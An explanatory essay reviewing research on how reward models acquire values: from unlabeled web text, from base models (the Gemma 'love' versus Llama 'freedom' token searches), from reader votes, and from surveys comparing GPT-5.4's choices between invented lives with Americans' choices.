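The 3B policy improved by 15.2 points on MATH with the trained reward model and by 13.1 points with the untrained control, so the web text accounts for only 2.1 of the 15.2 points. In the other three settings, it accounts for 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 points. The 0.7-point gain is about nine of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test.

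Random scores may help because only the scoring layer is random. The underlying model's internal representation of an answer may already reflect whether the answer is tidy, complete or correct, and a random layer can pick up some of this by chance. The gaps between the scores may be tiny, but dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to produce full-sized training updates. Fan and colleagues also report the best point each policy reached over five passes through the training problems, so every row of the table except the first benefits somewhat from luck.

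The web-text model beat the control in all four settings, which is consistent evidence of a small effect but much weaker evidence that 11 million tokens of web text can replace human judges.

### Why scores rise without human labels

These models came to agree more often with human judges of answers, even though nobody told them which ending was better. Fan and colleagues suggest that web text contains much latent human judgment. A person who explains a proof online has usually discarded some bad explanations first, and forum users tend to keep correcting an answer until it is right. On this view, the true endings are better than most other endings someone could write for the same opening, and the model learns what makes them better.

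Perhaps training on raw text only makes the model better at detecting whether an answer fits the question and is consistent with itself. Many bad benchmark answers miss part of the question or contradict themselves, so a model that had learned only this kind of coherence would score them lower and agree with human judges more often than before.

The models may also have had the ability already. Llama and Qwen had already trained on trillions of tokens before anyone attached a scoring layer, and 11 million more can't have added much to their knowledge of mathematics, let alone safety. They lacked a connection between that knowledge and the score, and almost any training that rewards attention to content might supply one.

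Mathematics is the worst subject for telling these explanations apart, because coherence and quality are closest there. In the problem about the 24-by-48-foot room, only 16 feet fits the other numbers. An ending that gives 18 feet is both incoherent and wrong, so a model that detects the incoherence will appear to reward correct answers.

If someone asks how to tell a friend that his business plan is hopeless, a kind reply and a contemptuous one can follow the question equally well. To prefer the kind reply, a reward model must have learned more than which replies fit the question. Fan and colleagues did not train on coherent pages full of bad advice, which would be one way to test whether their models had learned more than that.

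The gain on safety is probably not evidence of latent judgment, even though refusing to help with a crime is not a mathematical skill. Pages about cuboids and Taylor series contain almost no judgments about crime, so the values of the people who wrote them can hardly have caused the gain. A more likely cause is a general improvement in reading questions and answers, together with knowledge from the starting model.

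Another experiment by Fan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained three versions of the Llama 3B model on a mixture of four ordinary preference datasets. On RewardBench 2, this training added 6.5 points to the score of the base model, 10.4 to that of the reward model already trained on web text, and 13.1 to that of Meta's instruction-tuned version. The gains on safety, in the same order, were 8.1, 24.4 and 22.6 points.

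Training on mathematical web text first tripled the model's safety gains from labeled comparisons. The preferences about safety presumably came from the labels, and the web text seems to have prepared the model to learn them. The web text didn't need to contain any preferences about safety to have this effect. The result is useful for developers, and Fan and colleagues compare the web-text stage to the extra pretraining that many language models go through before their final tuning.

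I think coherence and existing ability explain most of what Fan and colleagues found. Latent judgment probably plays some part in mathematics, where writers take care to be right, but the experiments can't isolate it.

### Same benchmark score, different reward

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (the study of picture captions) shows the starting model's contribution more clearly, because it leaves every parameter of that model unchanged. The starting model is a Qwen model that reads both pictures and text, and only a scoring layer on top of it is trained. In the smallest version, this layer has 2,048 parameters. Training can change which of the model's existing features count towards the score, but it can't create new ones.

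The layer learned to score a caption above an altered copy. A program made the copies by, for example, changing a red fence to a blue one, shuffling the sentences, or attaching the end of another picture's caption. With the largest Qwen model, the layer scored 72.4% on a benchmark of human preferences, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. All the features it used were already in the frozen model before the training on captions. On another benchmark, asking the same frozen model which answer was better scored 64.6%, compared with 59.9% for the trained layer.

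Still, the choice of comparisons mattered a great deal. When the researchers took rejected captions only from other pictures, the reward model got 99% of its training comparisons right but did slightly worse on a benchmark than the untrained model. Of their setups, this is the closest to Fan and colleagues' method, which also takes its rejected text from elsewhere.

A simplified calculation in the paper shows why this can happen. Suppose 90% of captions are accurate, whatever the picture. Accurate and inaccurate captions about horses are then both more common under pictures of horses than in the whole collection, by the same factor. The ideal score is the logarithm of that factor, as derived earlier, so it depends on the caption's topic but not on its accuracy.

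If the rejected caption is an altered copy of the original, both captions have the same topic and accuracy no longer cancels out. One original in ten is inaccurate, so if every alteration turns an accurate caption into an inaccurate one or the reverse, the accurate version is the original in 90% of the comparisons. The ideal gap between the two scores is then log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the model learns to prefer accuracy despite the inaccurate originals.

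The cancellation depends on a feature being equally common everywhere. This is roughly true of kindness or good prose but not of the answer "16 feet", which is common after the problem about the room and rare after most others. That answer therefore scores well even against endings taken from other texts. The calculation helps explain why Fan and colleagues saw their largest gains in mathematics, and it gives some reason to expect smaller gains from the same method on questions of taste or kindness.

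This study also produced the two scoring layers that tied on a benchmark but differed in judging hallucination. The researchers ranked the alterations by how much each one lowered the score from CLIP, a program that measures how well a caption matches a picture. They trained the first layer on the quarter that lowered the score most and the second on a quarter that barely changed it. The first layer scored 59.7% on the benchmark and the second scored 60.3%. The first was better at judging hallucination (78.4% versus 72.0%), while the second was better on reasoning questions (63.4% versus 56.8%).

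Part of the difference may come from CLIP's limit on caption length. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the alteration comes later than that. The alterations that CLIP failed to detect came from those pairs, so one of the layers learned mostly from changes near the end of long captions. This technical limit, which is not a difference in values, produced two reward models that would push a system in different directions. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have had no reason to choose between them.

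A reward model can also score high for reasons unrelated to the subject of the questions. On one group of questions about safety and bias, the smallest version of the reward model scored 99.8%, and a larger version that used the same recipe scored 18.7%. Length explains both scores, because the small model favored short answers, the large one favored long answers, and the safe answers in that group happened to be easy to identify by their length. Fan and colleagues' safety results also call for caution, though they come from a different benchmark and there is no direct evidence that length explains the gains.

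In another test, the researchers trained a scoring layer to prefer captions that people had written over captions that a model had written for the same pictures. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gets 50%, and the captions it chose mentioned more objects that weren't in the picture than randomly chosen captions did. The layer had learned to recognize human authors rather than apply human standards. Recognizing human authors doesn't help it choose between two machine-written answers, and can make its choices worse.

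Benchmark scores also didn't predict which reward model would be most useful. The researchers trained one more layer on a system's own outputs, to score those that passed an automatic check above those that failed. About 70% of the pairs were answers to questions, checked for correctness. The rest were captions, which a program checked for objects that weren't in the picture. Picking captions with this layer reduced the rate of invented objects by 5.1 points compared with the system's default captions, even though the layer's score on a preference benchmark fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The program that labeled the caption pairs also measured the improvement, so the captions may not have become more accurate in other ways.

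A higher score on a preference benchmark shows that a reward model agrees more often with the people who labeled those pairs. It doesn't show what the model responds to, or whether the model would still agree with those people about answers from a system trained to maximize the model's rewards.

### What "unlabeled" means in other projects

Several other reward models have a training stage that their makers call unsupervised or unlabeled, but the text is often quite different from an ordinary web page.

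*GRAM* (the foundation reward model) uses prompts that each come with two responses. In the first stage, the model learns to generate both responses from the prompt, without labels for which is better. In the second, it learns to pick the better one from labeled comparisons. The researchers took 400,000 examples from a collection of preference data and ignored the labels during the first stage to simulate unlabeled data. The finished model scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model with the same starting point. This shows that training on unlabeled pairs of responses prepares a model well for judging them. We can conclude little about web text from this result, because the responses in such collections come mostly from language models.

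Its successor, GRAM-R², uses self-training. A reward model trained on labeled comparisons judges unlabeled ones, writes out its reasons, and then trains on those judgments and reasons. The new pairs have no human labels, but the model judges them by a standard it learned from the earlier labels. Self-training can spread the model's mistakes to new subjects as easily as its preferences.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train a reward model mostly without judgments of which answer is better. Their method, POLAR, measures how different two policies are. The reward model learns to recognize whether two texts come from the same language model, and it can then give high scores to answers that resemble those of a chosen target. Its preferences therefore depend on the target, so the same reward model will favor caution if a developer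 picks a cautious target and flattery if the target is a flatterer. Dou and colleagues also tune the model on human rankings after this stage.

| Project | What has no labels | Main source of the text | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Openings and endings of web passages | Web pages | Choice of pages, instruction-tuned starting models, benchmark used to compare recipes |
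| *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* | Captions and altered copies | Captions, edited by a program | List of alterations, labeled benchmark used to choose where the scoring layer attaches |
| *GRAM* | Pairs of responses | Language models | Labeled comparisons in the second stage |
| GRAM-R² | Pairs of responses | Language models | Labeled comparisons that train the first judge |
| Dou and colleagues | Outputs of different models | Language models | Choice of target, human rankings in the last stage |

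*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that signals which reduce the need for human evaluation may still depend on references, rules or environments that people created. The signals in the last three rows of the table also depend on language models that developers had probably trained with human feedback. Much of the "unlabeled" text is therefore a product of earlier annotators' preferences. Fan and colleagues' project is the only one of these that tests whether ordinary web pages can train a reward model, using about 7,000 passages of mathematics.

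### Votes by readers

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained the base model on web data before training it on human comparisons. They paired answers from Stack Exchange and comments from Reddit, and counted the one with more votes in each pair as better. They also used Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed. After this extra stage, the model needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy.

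This text was as free as Fan and colleagues', but it wasn't unlabeled in the same sense, because a vote is a judgment by somebody who has read the text. A continuation comparison contains no such judgment. The page also shows some of the alternatives, since the losing answer appears below the winning one. A reversed edit is better evidence of a choice between alternatives, because the editor who reversed it had both versions available and chose one.

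Votes also depend on how many people see an answer. Suppose 1,000 people read the answer at the top of a page and 40 vote for it, while 100 people scroll down to another answer and 10 vote for that one. The top answer gets more votes, although readers of the lower one were more than twice as likely to approve of it. Answers posted early collect more votes for the same reason. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one of the four that Fan and colleagues combined, partly corrects for this by counting a Reddit comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and still has more votes.

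Voting also takes much less effort than writing. A writer may spend an hour on a careful answer, and a reader can upvote it in a second because the first line is funny. Votes therefore reflect readers' preferences, which continuation comparisons leave out, but perhaps their most impulsive ones. Votes also count equally, however much each reader has at stake. If 300 people upvote a cruel reply to the man who wants to close the library, his one downvote barely changes the total.

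## Experiments that trace a reward model's values to its base model

Even a developer who never makes a continuation comparison starts from a language model trained on web text. We can find out how much a reward model keeps from that language model by comparing reward models that differ in little besides their base model.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten public reward models. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, starting one from Google's Gemma 2 and the other from Meta's Llama 3.2. Of all possible one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma reward model scored "LOVE" highest and the Llama one scored "freedom" highest.

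### Scoring every one-word answer

This result comes from a method called exhaustive token search. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. The researchers attached one token to the question as its answer, recorded the score, and repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer, so the search can't miss the highest-scoring one. The search covers only one-token answers because Llama 3 has about 16 billion possible two-token answers.

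The contrast between the tops of the two lists is smaller than it sounds. "LOVE" came fourth on the Llama list, behind three spellings of "freedom". It scored 3.25, compared with 3.36 for "freedom". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means "freedom" has only a 53% chance of being preferred to "LOVE".

The base model explains only part of the rankings. Both reward models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and "homosexuals" was second from last on the Llama list. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of preference datasets, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

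### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between "love" and "freedom" with two word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and the other covers communion, or relationships with other people, with words such as "family" and "friends". The researchers completed word stems such as "win*" by hand because automatic completion would have added "winter". This produced 963 words, and they used the 162 nouns among them to compare ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama.

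They also varied the question, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings (such as "ever" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for one word into 27 positive prompts. They used another 27 prompts to ask for the worst thing. For each model and prompt, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each list. They used ranks because raw scores from different models aren't comparable. In the 2025 study, the average score was about −30 for one model and about 17 for another.

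On the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The effect size was between 0.40 and 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the results followed a normal curve, a d of 0.4 would mean that the two groups overlap a lot, and that a randomly chosen result from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

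The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, with Gemma models ranking agency words higher as answers to "the worst thing". This is good evidence that the scores reflect something like a value, because a model that simply gave high scores to warm or common words would rank "love" high whatever the question.

A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, did less well on this test. On the positive prompts, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the ranking of care words clearly reversed on the negative prompts. Llama models ranked authority words higher as both the greatest thing and the worst, which looks more like a tendency to score those words high than respect for authority.

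Training pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers, so the top of each ranking matters most. On average, the top ten tokens for Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words. Llama models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, but the gap was smaller, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

This comparison alone can't show that the base model is responsible. Three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama ones has more than 8 billion. Developers also used different data and methods for some of them.

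### The difference between two language models as a reward

If reward models inherit the difference, the language models they start from should already show it. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each of 82 nouns as an answer to the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions showed the same split between agency and communion, including the reversal on negative prompts. The pretrained result matters most for the question of web text because it suggests that the difference existed before Google and Meta trained the models on example answers and human comparisons.

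They also compared the language models in a way that treats the difference between them as a reward. When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually penalize it for moving far from where it started. The best solution to that problem gives each answer y to prompt x the probability

P_after(y|x) = P_before(y|x) × e^(k·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, k measures how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can rearrange this to recover the reward from the two models:

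r(x, y) = (1/k) × log[P_after(y|x)/P_before(y|x)] + c(x)

The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was derived from the other. With Gemma as the "before" model and Llama as the "after" model, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. This reward has the same form as the ideal continuation score, but it compares an answer's probability in two models, while the score compares the answer's probability after the prompt with its probability in a pool.

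The plain ratio has a practical problem, which some invented numbers illustrate.

| Answer | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.52 |
| Fragment of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | almost 0 |

The fragment of code would have the highest log ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so an answer counts only if at least one model is reasonably likely to give it.

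A test of the weighted score compared the original Gemma with a copy trained to answer the positive prompts with ten words such as "duty" and "obedience". The score ranked all ten words at the top when the prompts were formatted as in training.

They then compared the real models on the question about the greatest thing ever. Among the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" had the highest score going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest score went to the asterisks that make text bold, which Gemma often puts around its answer. The score therefore reflects formatting habits as well as what we would call values.

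Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models, with Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest tokens. The gap generally grew with model size.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments, because they combine models from only two families, and models within a family share data and methods. The gap may also grow with model size for a reason other than stronger values. The weighted score rises when a model puts most of its probability on one answer, so if larger models give their top word a higher probability, the gap will widen even if they rank the words in the same order.

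### Training on identical comparisons

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models to separate the base model's influence from the effects of everything a developer does later. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and used the same comparisons and training settings for both. They used a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

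In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps. The Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower. The Llama model moved the other way, scoring "families" higher and "decision" lower. The rankings of agency and communion words then settled, but a gap between the models remained.

More comparisons reduced the gap, and the choice of dataset made little difference. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's. The gap between it and the other two did not close even with the largest sample, and it seemed to widen in the Skywork run.

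Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method, GRM, preserves the base model's ability to write text while training it to score. This may also preserve more of the base model's values, though nobody has tested that explanation separately. The number of comparisons needed to close the gap seems to depend on the base model and the training method, so 100,000 isn't a general threshold.

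In these runs, Christian and colleagues trained only one reward model for each combination of base model and data, so we don't know how much the gap would vary if they repeated a run. Google and Meta had also already instruction-tuned the two starting models. The controlled runs show that a difference persists after training on identical comparisons, but we need the results from the pretrained models to argue that it began before instruction tuning.

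Even if the gap closed completely, that would show only that the two reward models had become similar. Both might have moved towards the annotators' preferences, which could be further from a user's considered values than where either model started.

### Why comparisons leave differences in place

The Bradley-Terry formula suggests one reason why preference data may change values so slowly. Suppose a reward model's score is the quality of an answer plus w times the amount of emphasis it puts on freedom:

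score = quality + w × freedom

If both answers in a comparison emphasize freedom equally, that term cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The loss then doesn't depend on w, so the comparison does not directly push w away from the value the model inherited.

Many preference comparisons seem to contain little information about values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined two popular preference datasets and found that the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar stances on topics such as immigration and differed mostly in length, tone and style. Training language models on these datasets changed the models' own stances very little.

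Bhatia and colleagues then used a language model to generate roughly 9,500 pairs of answers, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. One common method of preference training now shifted the models' stances substantially. But PPO, which uses a separate reward model, barely moved them, probably because it penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. A base model's values can therefore reach a finished chatbot through both the reward model's scores and this penalty.

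### Related results for language models

A concurrent paper, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in how language models balance honesty and kindness. It used situations from a study of human politeness. In one, someone bakes a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted, and the speaker must choose among eight replies. People who want to be both honest and kind often say something like "not amazing".

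The researchers fitted a formula to the models' choices:

P(reply) ∝ exp[α(w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × presentation)]

"Information" measures how well the listener could work out the speaker's real opinion, and "kindness" measures how good the implied opinion would make the listener feel. "Presentation" measures how well the reply conveys the balance between the two that the speaker wants to project. The weights show how much each goal counts, and α shows how consistently the speaker follows them.

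Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods. The weights the models gave to values such as kindness and information changed most in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasizes harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than the one that emphasizes following instructions. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama with either dataset, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, as in Christian and colleagues' training runs.

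Both studies found that differences between base models last, but their results for Qwen are hard to reconcile. Its reward model leaned most towards communion in the one-word test, yet in the cake test Qwen generally put less weight on kindness than Llama did. The studies used different sizes of Qwen, and a reward model may behave differently from a language model. Still, one test is a poor basis for calling a whole family of models caring or individualistic.

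*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The researchers trained two base models, OLMo and T5, separately on each model's instruction dataset, with three random seeds per combination. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data.

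Grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.10, and grouping by instruction data gave 0.03. The score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. The base model mattered more, but its groups still overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the text they learned from may not explain the whole difference.

Other results suggest a larger role for training after pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on example answers, usually the first stage of instruction tuning, can quickly change a language model's stances. They trained the same Llama model separately on two sets of answers. One set made it much more neutral about immigration within the first tenth of training, and the other made it more supportive.

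*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked the values expressed by Olmo 3, a newer model whose developers have published all its training stages and data. Those values changed most during training on example answers and on preferences. Training on example answers made the model more cautious about harmful requests, and preference training undid much of that caution.

These findings are compatible with inheritance, since a base model can leave a lasting difference between two systems even when later training changes both a great deal. But values inherited from the base model were not necessarily learned from web text, because most of the base models in these experiments had already had some of that later training.

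### From the base model back to the writers

Nobody seems to have repeated the token search on reward models built from newer families. The published results cover Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which all date from 2024 or earlier, so we don't know whether current models differ in the same direction or by as much.

The answers in the experiments are also much shorter than a chatbot's usual answers. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used an automatic search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens and saw similar patterns, but those answers are still far shorter than a page of advice. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" might give a high score to advice to take a job in another city, or it might score that advice entirely on whether it mentions the rent.

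The hardest step is tracing a base model's values to the people who wrote its training text, because developers reveal so little about that text. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, lists only broad categories of sources, such as web documents, code and science articles. NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for Llama 3.2 describes the training data as up to 9 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources".

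The models differ in more than their text. Google trained Gemma 2 2B to match a larger model's word probabilities instead of simply predicting the next word in each document. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down a larger model and training the result with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. A preference for "love" or "freedom" could have come from one of these larger models, from the filters each company applied, or from the mixture of web pages and code.

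Even if the text is responsible, the experiments don't show which writers influenced the ranking. "Freedom" appears in slogans, car advertisements, and essays that took months to write, and "love" appears in letters to dying parents and on pages that sell greeting cards. A model that learned either word from any of these sources could give the same ranking.

A direct test would be to train several base models from scratch, changing only the text, and then build a reward model on each with identical comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different text for their own question, but rejected it as too expensive. Outsiders can at least search Olmo 3's training data for pages that praise freedom or love and see who published them, which they can't do for Llama or Gemma.

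## Surveys that compare text-trained models with people

We can ask a model and a sample of people the same questions and see how closely their answers match, even though we can't trace the model's preferences back to the people who wrote its training text. The best evidence that text carries something like considered values comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which asked Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of invented lives.

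### Choosing between two lives

Each option was a story of three to five paragraphs that followed a person's work, family, friendships and hobbies until their death. A pair might consist of a long-married nurse who dies at 84 and a touring musician who earns more, never marries and dies at 71. The question was "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

The researchers started from 28 basic stories and randomly varied some details. Age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and household income from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation. In a quarter of the pairs, one story also included a sentence about hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours. Because these details varied randomly, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

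People answered online in spring 2025. Each saw six pairs, and most came back about four weeks later for six more, including one they had already seen. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed checks for AI use. They weighted the remaining 2,907 respondents to resemble the US adult population.

To make sure GPT-5.4 couldn't do well just by having read the results, Abdel Haq and colleagues ran it before anyone had published how people chose between these stories. Chandra (2025), in *Living Large or Long*, had publicly registered the survey a year earlier, but the registration describes only the design. The model may still have learned from older research roughly how people trade income for years of life.

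Abdel Haq and colleagues call their hypothesis the revelation conjecture. Its weakest form is that a suitably prompted language model's choices give at least some statistical information about people's preferences. Its strongest form is that preferences estimated from the model equal those estimated from people, apart from sampling error. Neither form requires the model to understand what it is choosing.

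### Noise, disagreement and accuracy

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice more often, about 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately and about 68% when it could reason first. The corresponding correlations (the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements) are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36.

Outperforming one other person is a weak test of a model, because that person may have unusual tastes or may have chosen carelessly. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore separately estimated how randomly people answer, how much their real preferences differ, and how well the model identifies what most people prefer.

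The repeated pairs show how random the answers are. People chose the same life both times in 74% of cases, a correlation of 0.49. Suppose people answer at random a fraction ν of the time and otherwise give their real preference. Both answers are real with probability (1 − ν)², and otherwise they match only by chance, so the correlation is (1 − ν)². Setting this equal to 0.49 gives a ν of about 0.3. The same calculation gives 9% random answers for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 6% with it.

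People agreed with one another less than they agreed with their own earlier answers, which suggests that their tastes really differ. The researchers estimate that 30% of answers are random and that, in an average pair, 80% of people prefer the same life. That life therefore gets only 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of the answers.

Always predicting the more popular life would match a random respondent 71% of the time, the highest rate possible when predicting the same choice for everyone. GPT-5.4 comes close to that limit. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identifies the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it. These estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the 86% estimate is compatible with accuracy from about 63% to 100%.

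The calculation also assumes that each person has one fixed preference for each pair and that every change of answer is random. But people chose differently a month later in about a quarter of the repeated pairs, and they may have been in a different mood, like the office workers whose choice of snack depended on the time of day. P* would leave the two lives unranked for anyone who changed their answer.

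### The price of a longer life

Predicting which life people choose is easier than predicting how much they care about each part of it. To compare these amounts, Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices and expressed the value of each feature in terms of income. A basic story with a value of 0.5, for instance, improves on the average story as much as multiplying income by e^0.5 would, a rise of about 65%.

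| Comparison with people | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Majority preference identified | 86% | 92% |
| Slope for the values of the 28 stories | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Value of longevity, relative to income | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Weight on hardship at work, relative to income | 32% lower | 75% higher |
| Effect of which story comes first (people = 1) | −5.15 | 1.68 |

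A slope of 1 means that when people value one story more than another by a certain amount, the model's choices imply the same difference on average. The researchers acknowledge that the slope of 1.00 is partly luck, but neither slope differs significantly from 1. This is the most impressive result in the study, because the stories differ in marriage, friendship and community as well as in numbers, and GPT-5.4 was not given values for any of these.

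GPT-5.4 did less well on longevity. Its immediate answers gave more weight to a longer life than people's did, though the gap could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching the values behind them. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to whatever stands out in a story, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition.

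The order of the stories also influenced both people and GPT-5.4. The model's immediate answers shifted about five times as much as people's, and in the opposite direction. Random ordering cancels this bias in the averages, but a developer who asked about a single pair could get a different answer by swapping the stories.

### Whether writing reveals more than behavior

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that what people write about their experiences may sometimes reveal their life preferences better than their behavior does, because temptation, present bias and inattention distort behavior. They mention online discussions of career regret, and obituaries that summarize what mattered most in a life. If they are right, a model trained on text could reflect people's considered values more closely than one trained on what people click or buy.

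However, their experiment compares the model with survey answers, not with behavior. The choices were hypothetical, which may have helped in one way, since a person comparing two finished lives isn't craving a cigarette or rushing to meet a deadline. But nobody received the life they chose, the typical respondent spent only 2.2 minutes on a pair, and respondents may have picked the life they wished they wanted. Chandra's registration describes planned tests of whether such hypothetical choices measure underlying preferences.

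To show that writing is the better guide, we would need cases in which writing and behavior conflict and independent evidence shows which is right. On longevity, for example, GPT-5.4 may be wrong about how much people value a longer life. Or perhaps respondents were so absorbed in the musician's story that they paid too little attention to her age at death, in which case the model could be closer to what they would say after an hour's thought. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because it uses the respondents' answers as the standard. Abdel Haq and colleagues accept that models may be repeating people's biases, and propose tests in settings where researchers know the best decision.

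Even a perfect estimate of the majority's preference would not establish what is good for each person. If one person in five prefers the less popular life, a reward model that always favors the popular one will push a chatbot towards the wrong advice for that person. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.4 more about each respondent did not meaningfully improve its predictions of people's choices. In one test they gave it the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another they added the respondent's attitudes to matters such as risk, money and a long life.

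Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found the same with a much larger collection of psychology experiments, covering 208,021 participants. Adding personal details to the prompt barely changed how well models predicted individuals, with differences between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. One plausible reason, offered by Abdel Haq and colleagues, is that many texts reveal little or nothing about who wrote them, so a model has few chances to learn which preferences go with which kind of person.

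### Text or tuning

Developers train models like GPT-5.4 on text and also tune them on human feedback. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested only tuned models, since a base model may give inconsistent answers to a question with two options. We therefore can't tell from their study how much of the match with people comes from the writers of web pages and how much from paid annotators.

Binz and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the base models predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. The average gap between instruction-tuned models and their base models was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. A model thus seems able to learn a lot about how people behave from text alone, and tuning makes its predictions slightly worse.

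*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted more than 10,000 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. But the tuned models predicted better about four times as often as the base models for games played only once, and about twice as often for choices between lotteries.

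Shapira and colleagues explain that tuning shifts a model's predictions towards behavior people approve of. These predictions work well when people act roughly as textbooks recommend, but badly when they bluff or take revenge for an earlier insult. Choosing between two life stories resembles choosing between lotteries because it involves no opponent and no history, so tuning may have helped GPT-5.4. But we can't be sure, partly because Binz and colleagues found tuned models worse in every type of experiment they examined.

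Predicting behavior is also different from learning the values people hold on reflection. Suppose a seller turns down a good offer because the buyer was rude to him in the previous round. A base model that predicts the refusal has learned something true about how people act on impulse. A tuned model that predicts acceptance may be closer to what the seller would endorse the next day, but its standard for a good choice came from annotators and developers, not from the seller.

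Earlier work on opinion surveys also suggests that tuning changes whose views a model expresses. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and co-authors, which found that training on human feedback narrowed the range of opinions towards those of particular groups. They also cite a 2025 study by Suh and co-authors, which found that tuned models were much worse than base models at predicting opinions.

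### Reward models and opinion polls

A language model may be able to predict what people prefer even if a reward model built on it does not score those preferences highly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) therefore compared seven public reward models directly with survey respondents. The first set had 493 questions from Pew Research Center polls, with answers from 60 social groups. The second came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models that includes the participants' backgrounds.

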